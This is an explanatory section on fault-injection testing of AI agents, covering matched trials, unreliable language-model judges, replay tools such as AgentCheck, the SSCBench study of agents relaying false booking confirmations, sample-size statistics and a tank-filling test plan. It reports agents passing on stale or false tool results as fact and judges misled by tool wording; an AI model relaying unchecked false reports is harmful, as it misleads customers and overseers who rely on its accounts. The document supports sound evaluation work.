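Some wrong inputs are predictable because people who work with a system learn which readings are misleading. Joo and Kim tested whether agents benefit from this knowledge by replaying nine tasks from their plant's records with four open-weight models. One task included a humidity reading whose label suggested the wrong location. Agents avoided the most tempting mistake in 60.5% of runs when given only the readings' names and units, and in 80.2% when given a written description of the plant that included each sensor's known faults.

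The improvement is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3 to 38 points. It came mainly from tasks where the description stated the answer, and a description of known faults can't prepare an agent for new ones.

The agents also needed to be given the information directly. When the plant's operating journal was available only through a search tool, they used that tool in just 4 of 80 diagnosis runs. Designers who have written a signal inventory should therefore put the relevant entries in the agent's prompt.

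## Testing whether an agent notices and recovers

An agent with good sensors, filters and instructions may still miss a wrong input, and only testing can reveal this before an accident. The usual method is fault injection, in which a tester introduces a known fault and records what the agent does. The tester knows what was wrong and when it started, whereas in ordinary operation faults are rare and nobody may ever learn the true value.

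### The procedure

1. **List the faults.** Each condition in the signal inventory that breaks an inference is a fault to test.
2. **Choose the size, onset and duration.** These determine how hard the fault is to notice and whether trying again can cure it. Kaynar and colleagues, for example, gave each retry after a timeout a 50% chance of success but made permission denials permanent.
3. **Run matched trials.** Each faulted run needs a clean run with the same task and starting conditions, so that only the fault differs.
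4. **Confirm that the fault reached the agent.** The record of what the agent received must contain the wrong value.
5. **Score detection, isolation, response and final outcome separately.**

A test that checks only the final outcome can miss careless work by the agent. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) had agents file reports in a real project-management system while their tools failed. In 318 of the 1,879 runs with a known result, the agent left the right files and records but failed the full requirements. In 311 of those 318 runs, it had skipped sources it was supposed to read.

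Tests should also score isolation separately. The benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) removes all signs that a fault was injected from the record of a run, then tests whether a diagnosis method can name the type of fault and the component affected.

### Faults that never arrive

Injected faults often fail to reach the agent. In Kraishan's experiment, some agents never called the affected tool, so renamed parameters occurred in only 74% of the trials meant to include them and missing tools in 71%, compared with 99% for timeouts. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, 118 of 2,100 planned faults never occurred, and 84 of the 307 faults meant to remove or degrade data changed nothing.

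Suppose a fault reaches the agent in 70% of trials and the agent notices it in half of those. Its detection rate is 50%, but counting the other trials as successes would raise the figure to 65%, and counting them as failures would lower it to 35%. Leaving them out gives the right figure here, but it can bias the result because the agent's choices determine which trials remain. Testers should therefore report how many trials they left out and why.

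A model that rarely uses its tools can look robust to injected errors. In an early analysis by Gurram, Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to reject 95% of them, but it had run no tool in 165 of 175 injected runs, so there was almost no tool output to corrupt. About 95% of its answers were wrong with or without the fault.

Before collecting data, Kraishan ran a self-test of the injection software on every task. The test confirmed that clean runs contained no injected fault, that each fault occurred exactly once, and that a corrupted result left the environment unchanged.

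### What happens without a fault

Runs without an injected fault show how often an agent reports a problem when there is none, as Kraishan's agents sometimes did. But these runs can still contain real faults. When a simulated tool returned a genuine error during these runs, agents acknowledged it 90% of the time, and it would have been wrong to count those reports as false alarms.

Clean runs also show how much the final result varies by chance. Two of Kraishan's clean runs agreed 63.3% of the time on average, ranging from 41.7% for the least consistent model to 84.4% for the most consistent. Runs with a timeout matched a clean run 59.6% of the time, which would look like serious harm without this comparison. Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

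An agent's average score over many tasks varies much less between runs than its result on a single task, so the average can be stable while individual results are unpredictable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each coding agent ten times on 500 tasks, and the best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which should make them always choose the most likely next word, did not remove the variation. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the standard deviation between repeated runs was only about 1 point.

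Matched trials let a tester separate a fault's effect from chance. Gurram estimates that an injected error raised the rate of wrong answers by a net 22 percentage points. In 286 of the 1,085 pairs, only the trial with the error gave a wrong answer, while in 47 pairs only the trial without it did.

### Unreliable judges

The 22-point estimate depends on how the tester marks the answers. It came from code that recalculated what the tools should have returned and compared that with what the agent did and reported. Two methods without access to the correct answers gave much lower estimates on the same pairs. A panel of three language models put the effect at 2.5 points, and a search for matching words put it at −3.2, as if the error had helped.

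Language models judge runs more consistently when they are given the correct answer and a simple question. Kaynar and colleagues asked two models to sort runs into types of behaviour, such as drifting from the goal or inventing an answer, and the models agreed with each other on 67% of runs. When the models instead compared final answers with the correct ones, they agreed on 94%.

Tool output that misleads an agent can also mislead the judge evaluating it. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool that returned 20 of 4,772 matching documents and reported "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that repeated this number would pass a check against the tool's output. In the paper's experiment, three language models judged 30 unsupported answers. Changing only the wording of the tool results switched all 90 verdicts from acceptance to rejection.

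### AgentCheck: changing one result

In a live system, a second run may differ because the tools return something new. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, reduce this problem by recording and replaying tool results:

1. The agent carries out the task with working tools, and the software records every result.
2. The agent starts again. The software replays the recorded results but changes one of them, for example by substituting an old value. If the agent then makes a call that is not in the recording, the call goes to the real tool.
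3. The developer adds a possible remedy, and the agent runs again with the same fault.

The researchers tested five combinations of model and software on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The best, using DeepSeek-V4 Pro, passed 105 scenarios, and the worst, using the older Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. All five did worst on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results that came without an error message. DeepSeek passed 29 of these 40 scenarios and Llama passed 13. In one scenario, a request for India's current population returned the 2011 census figure, and three of the five combinations reported it as current.

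Retrying failed calls raised Llama's passes from three to ten out of ten on both timeouts and permission denials. It presumably worked on permission denials because the fault affected only one call and the next reached a working tool. A real missing permission would still be missing on the second attempt, so this result is weak evidence of how well retrying would work in practice. On stale data, Llama passed three or four times out of ten whichever remedy was used, because a stale result gives the software no error to react to.

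Replaying results made the test repeatable, and the researchers got identical outcomes when they reran 36 scenarios. But the software injects only one fault at a time, and with only ten scenarios per fault type, an agent that passes all ten could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%.

### SSCBench: what a failure can prove

Suppose an airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a flight when it has not, and the agent passes this on to the customer. The agent may have looked up the booking before replying and ignored what it found, or it may never have looked. The customer gets the same false statement either way, but an agent that ignored the booking needs to use evidence better, while one that never looked needs to collect it.

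*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests five models on 120 cases in simulated shops and airlines, for a total of 1,191 faulted runs. It includes a case only after a check confirms that the agent can obtain evidence against the fault before first using the false fact, and it records whether the agent does so. The table covers 141 runs in which the tool falsely reported a successful change to a booking.

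| When the agent saw the contrary evidence | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 57 | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents relied on the false report in 101 runs, or 72% overall, but they had seen the contrary evidence in only 17 of those runs. Among all runs with timely evidence, agents relied on the false report in 30%. The groups contained different mixes of models, so the table doesn't prove that seeing the evidence caused the lower rate.

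DeepSeek-V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both relied on the false report in every run. But DeepSeek never saw the evidence against it in time, and Terra did in only two of 25 runs, so a tester can conclude almost nothing about whether either model would have ignored that evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna checked the booking in time in all 29 runs and relied on the false report in one.

Small details of the tools affected whether agents checked the report. When the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to read the booking again, the agents relied on the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76 of 115.

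He and colleagues also recommend scoring error prevention separately from later correction. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence arrived late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report by the end. In 17 other runs, the evidence arrived in time but the agent relied on the report anyway, and in 14 of those it still endorsed the report at the end. Withdrawing a statement also doesn't undo actions the agent or customer has already taken because of it.

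Automated judges had trouble with these distinctions. One language-model judge, which had been told what the fault was, assessed 20 faulted runs in which the agent had not relied on the fault. It wrongly reported reliance in 16 of them, compared with 5 of 32 clean runs. The judge seems to have responded to the presence of a fault as much as to the agent's behaviour.

### How many trials are enough

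A tester who sees an agent miss no faults in 300 independent trials can say, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below about 1%. If the agent misses a fault with probability p, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, and for 300 trials this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a shortcut that surgeons use for complications they have not yet seen. With more than 30 cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/n.

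| Misses in 300 independent trials | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 4.8% |

Repeating a scenario adds less information than testing a new one. If an agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, running 30 scenarios ten times each is worth only 30 trials, and the upper limit is 10% instead of 1%. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of the average score is

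σ<sub>b</sub>²/n + σ<sub>w</sub>²/(nT),

where σ<sub>b</sub>² is the variance between tasks and σ<sub>w</sub>² the variance between runs of the same task. More repeats reduce only the second term. If ρ is the intraclass correlation, nT runs are worth about

nT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On a set of general agent tasks, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. At those values, 300 runs made up of 30 scenarios repeated ten times are worth about 81 and 38 independent trials, and seeing no misses supports limits of roughly 4% and 8%. The correlation for noticing faults could be different, and a tester who has seen no misses can't estimate it from the results. It is safer to use 300 different scenarios.

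Adding more models doesn't replace new scenarios either. In *Taxi* (2026), four models judged 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in software. All four were wrong about 574 of them, whereas about 120 would be expected if their errors were independent.

These limits apply only to faults like those in the test. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a detector that found every planted failure in runs by three models. But the researchers created the failures by withholding the tools whose use the detector checked, and they acknowledge that this guaranteed that the detector would succeed. More trials of the same kind would have tightened the statistical limit without showing whether the detector could find other kinds of failure.

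Missing results also make a measured difference less certain. Gupta compared two kinds of feedback to agents and measured a gain of 1.1 points for GPT-4.1, but some runs had no known result. Depending on how those runs would have ended, the difference could have been anywhere from −4.6 to +11.1 points.

### Proof tests for hidden faults

A safeguard that passes a test before deployment may no longer work a year later. A high-level switch on a tank may not be needed for years, and if it breaks in the meantime, nothing visible changes. Industrial plants therefore use proof tests, in which technicians periodically create or simulate the dangerous condition and check that the safeguard acts.

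If hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ and a test every T hours finds and repairs them all, a failure lasts half an interval on average before someone finds it. The average chance that the safeguard is broken when needed is approximately

λT/2.

If a sensor has 0.000002 undetected failures an hour and is tested once a year, it will have an undetected failure about 0.9% of the time on average (0.000002 × 8,760/2). Testing it every three months reduces this to about 0.2%.

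An incomplete test leaves much more risk. For example, a technician who tests the electronics without moving the float won't discover that the float is stuck. If the yearly test can find only 80% of the possible failures, any others go undetected until someone replaces the sensor. With replacement every ten years, the average chance of failure rises to about 2.5%. The test must also end by returning the safeguard to service, a step that failed with the high-level switch at Buncefield.

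A deployed software agent doesn't wear out, but it may stop noticing faults after a provider replaces its model, or after someone edits its prompt or changes a tool's output. The closest counterpart to a proof test is chaos engineering, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces to software that Netflix used to deliberately cause failures in its working systems. Existing tools can disrupt a running system's network, storage or clocks, but *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) points out that they test whether the system survives, so the agent's response has to be measured separately.

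For an office agent, the tester could create a harmless record with a known value and have the tool return an outdated version of it. The agent should report the conflict, and the report should reach a person. Afterwards, the tester has to remove the false value from the agent's notes. The tester should repeat the test after every change to the model, prompt or tools, and also on a schedule, because providers may make changes without notice. If an unannounced change disables the agent's checks once a year on average, a weekly test that always detects the problem would leave them disabled about 1% of the time, and a monthly test about 4%. Each test should include several faults, because an agent that notices only half of such faults would pass a single-fault test half the time.

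### A test plan for the tank

The agent in this plan fills a simulated tank that overflows at 300 cm. The agent has two level sensors, A and B, and a flow meter on the inlet, and it normally closes the valve when A reads 280 cm. The tester prepares 300 different fillings, with starting levels from 180 to 220 cm and inflows from 0.8 to 1.2 cm a minute. Each filling runs once under each of the five conditions in the table, making 1,500 runs.

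| Condition | What the simulator does | Time allowed to notice | Correct diagnosis | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | – | No fault | Fill normally |
| Stuck sensor | A repeats one value from a random minute between 10 and 40 | 10 minutes | A is faulty | Use B, or close the valve |
| Drifting sensor | A loses 0.2 cm a minute, starting in the first 10 minutes | 30 minutes | A is faulty | Use B, or close the valve |
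| Delayed sensor | A's readings arrive 20 minutes late with correct timestamps, from a random minute between 10 and 40 | 10 minutes | A's readings are late | Use B, or close the valve |
| Real leak | The tank loses 0.2 cm a minute, starting in the first 10 minutes | 30 minutes | A leak is likely, and no single level sensor is to blame | Close the inlet and call someone |

The leak is a control, because an agent that blames sensor A for every disagreement would pass the three sensor tests but fail this one. The agent may close the inlet briefly to tell a leak from a faulty flow meter.

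For the delayed sensor, the tester can use a virtual clock, as *ContractBench* (2026) does for tests that depend on timing, so that simulated minutes don't depend on how fast the computer runs. But if the agent thinks for two minutes, the simulator has to advance the clock by two minutes and let the tank fill for that long.

After each run, the tester checks that the fault appeared in the agent's input while the valve was open. If it did not, the tester replaces that filling with another and reports how often this happened. If the agent has to request B's readings, the log should also record whether it did so before relying on A. Ordinary code scores the run using the simulator's true level and a fixed list of diagnoses, so no language model has to judge the agent's wording.

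The agent passes if it meets all of these criteria:

- **Detection.** It notices every sensor fault in time, in all 300 runs of each kind. This supports a miss rate below 1% for each.
- **False alarms.** It raises an alarm in at most three of the 300 clean runs, which supports a rate below 2.6% of fillings.
- **Isolation.** It gives a wrong or missing diagnosis in at most eight of the 300 runs for each sensor fault and for the leak, which supports an error rate below 5%.
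- **Response and outcome.** It responds correctly to every fault it notices, and the true level never exceeds 290 cm.

The detection criterion is strict enough to reject some good agents. An agent that misses one fault in 1,000 has only about a 41% chance of completing all 900 sensor-fault runs without a miss. With 1,000 fillings and up to four misses allowed for each fault, the test would still support the claim that the miss rate is below 1%, and the same agent would meet this criterion about 99% of the time. The tester must choose the number of trials and the permitted misses in advance. If the agent fails, the developers can fix it and test it again, but they need to use new fillings because they may have tuned the fix to the old ones.

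The plan doesn't include a fault that affects both level sensors. If the readings from A and B each drifted down by 0.2 cm a minute, they would match those from the leak, even with the inlet closed. The tester can add this as a sixth condition, and should pass the agent if it keeps the inlet closed, reports both possible causes and asks for a dipstick measurement.
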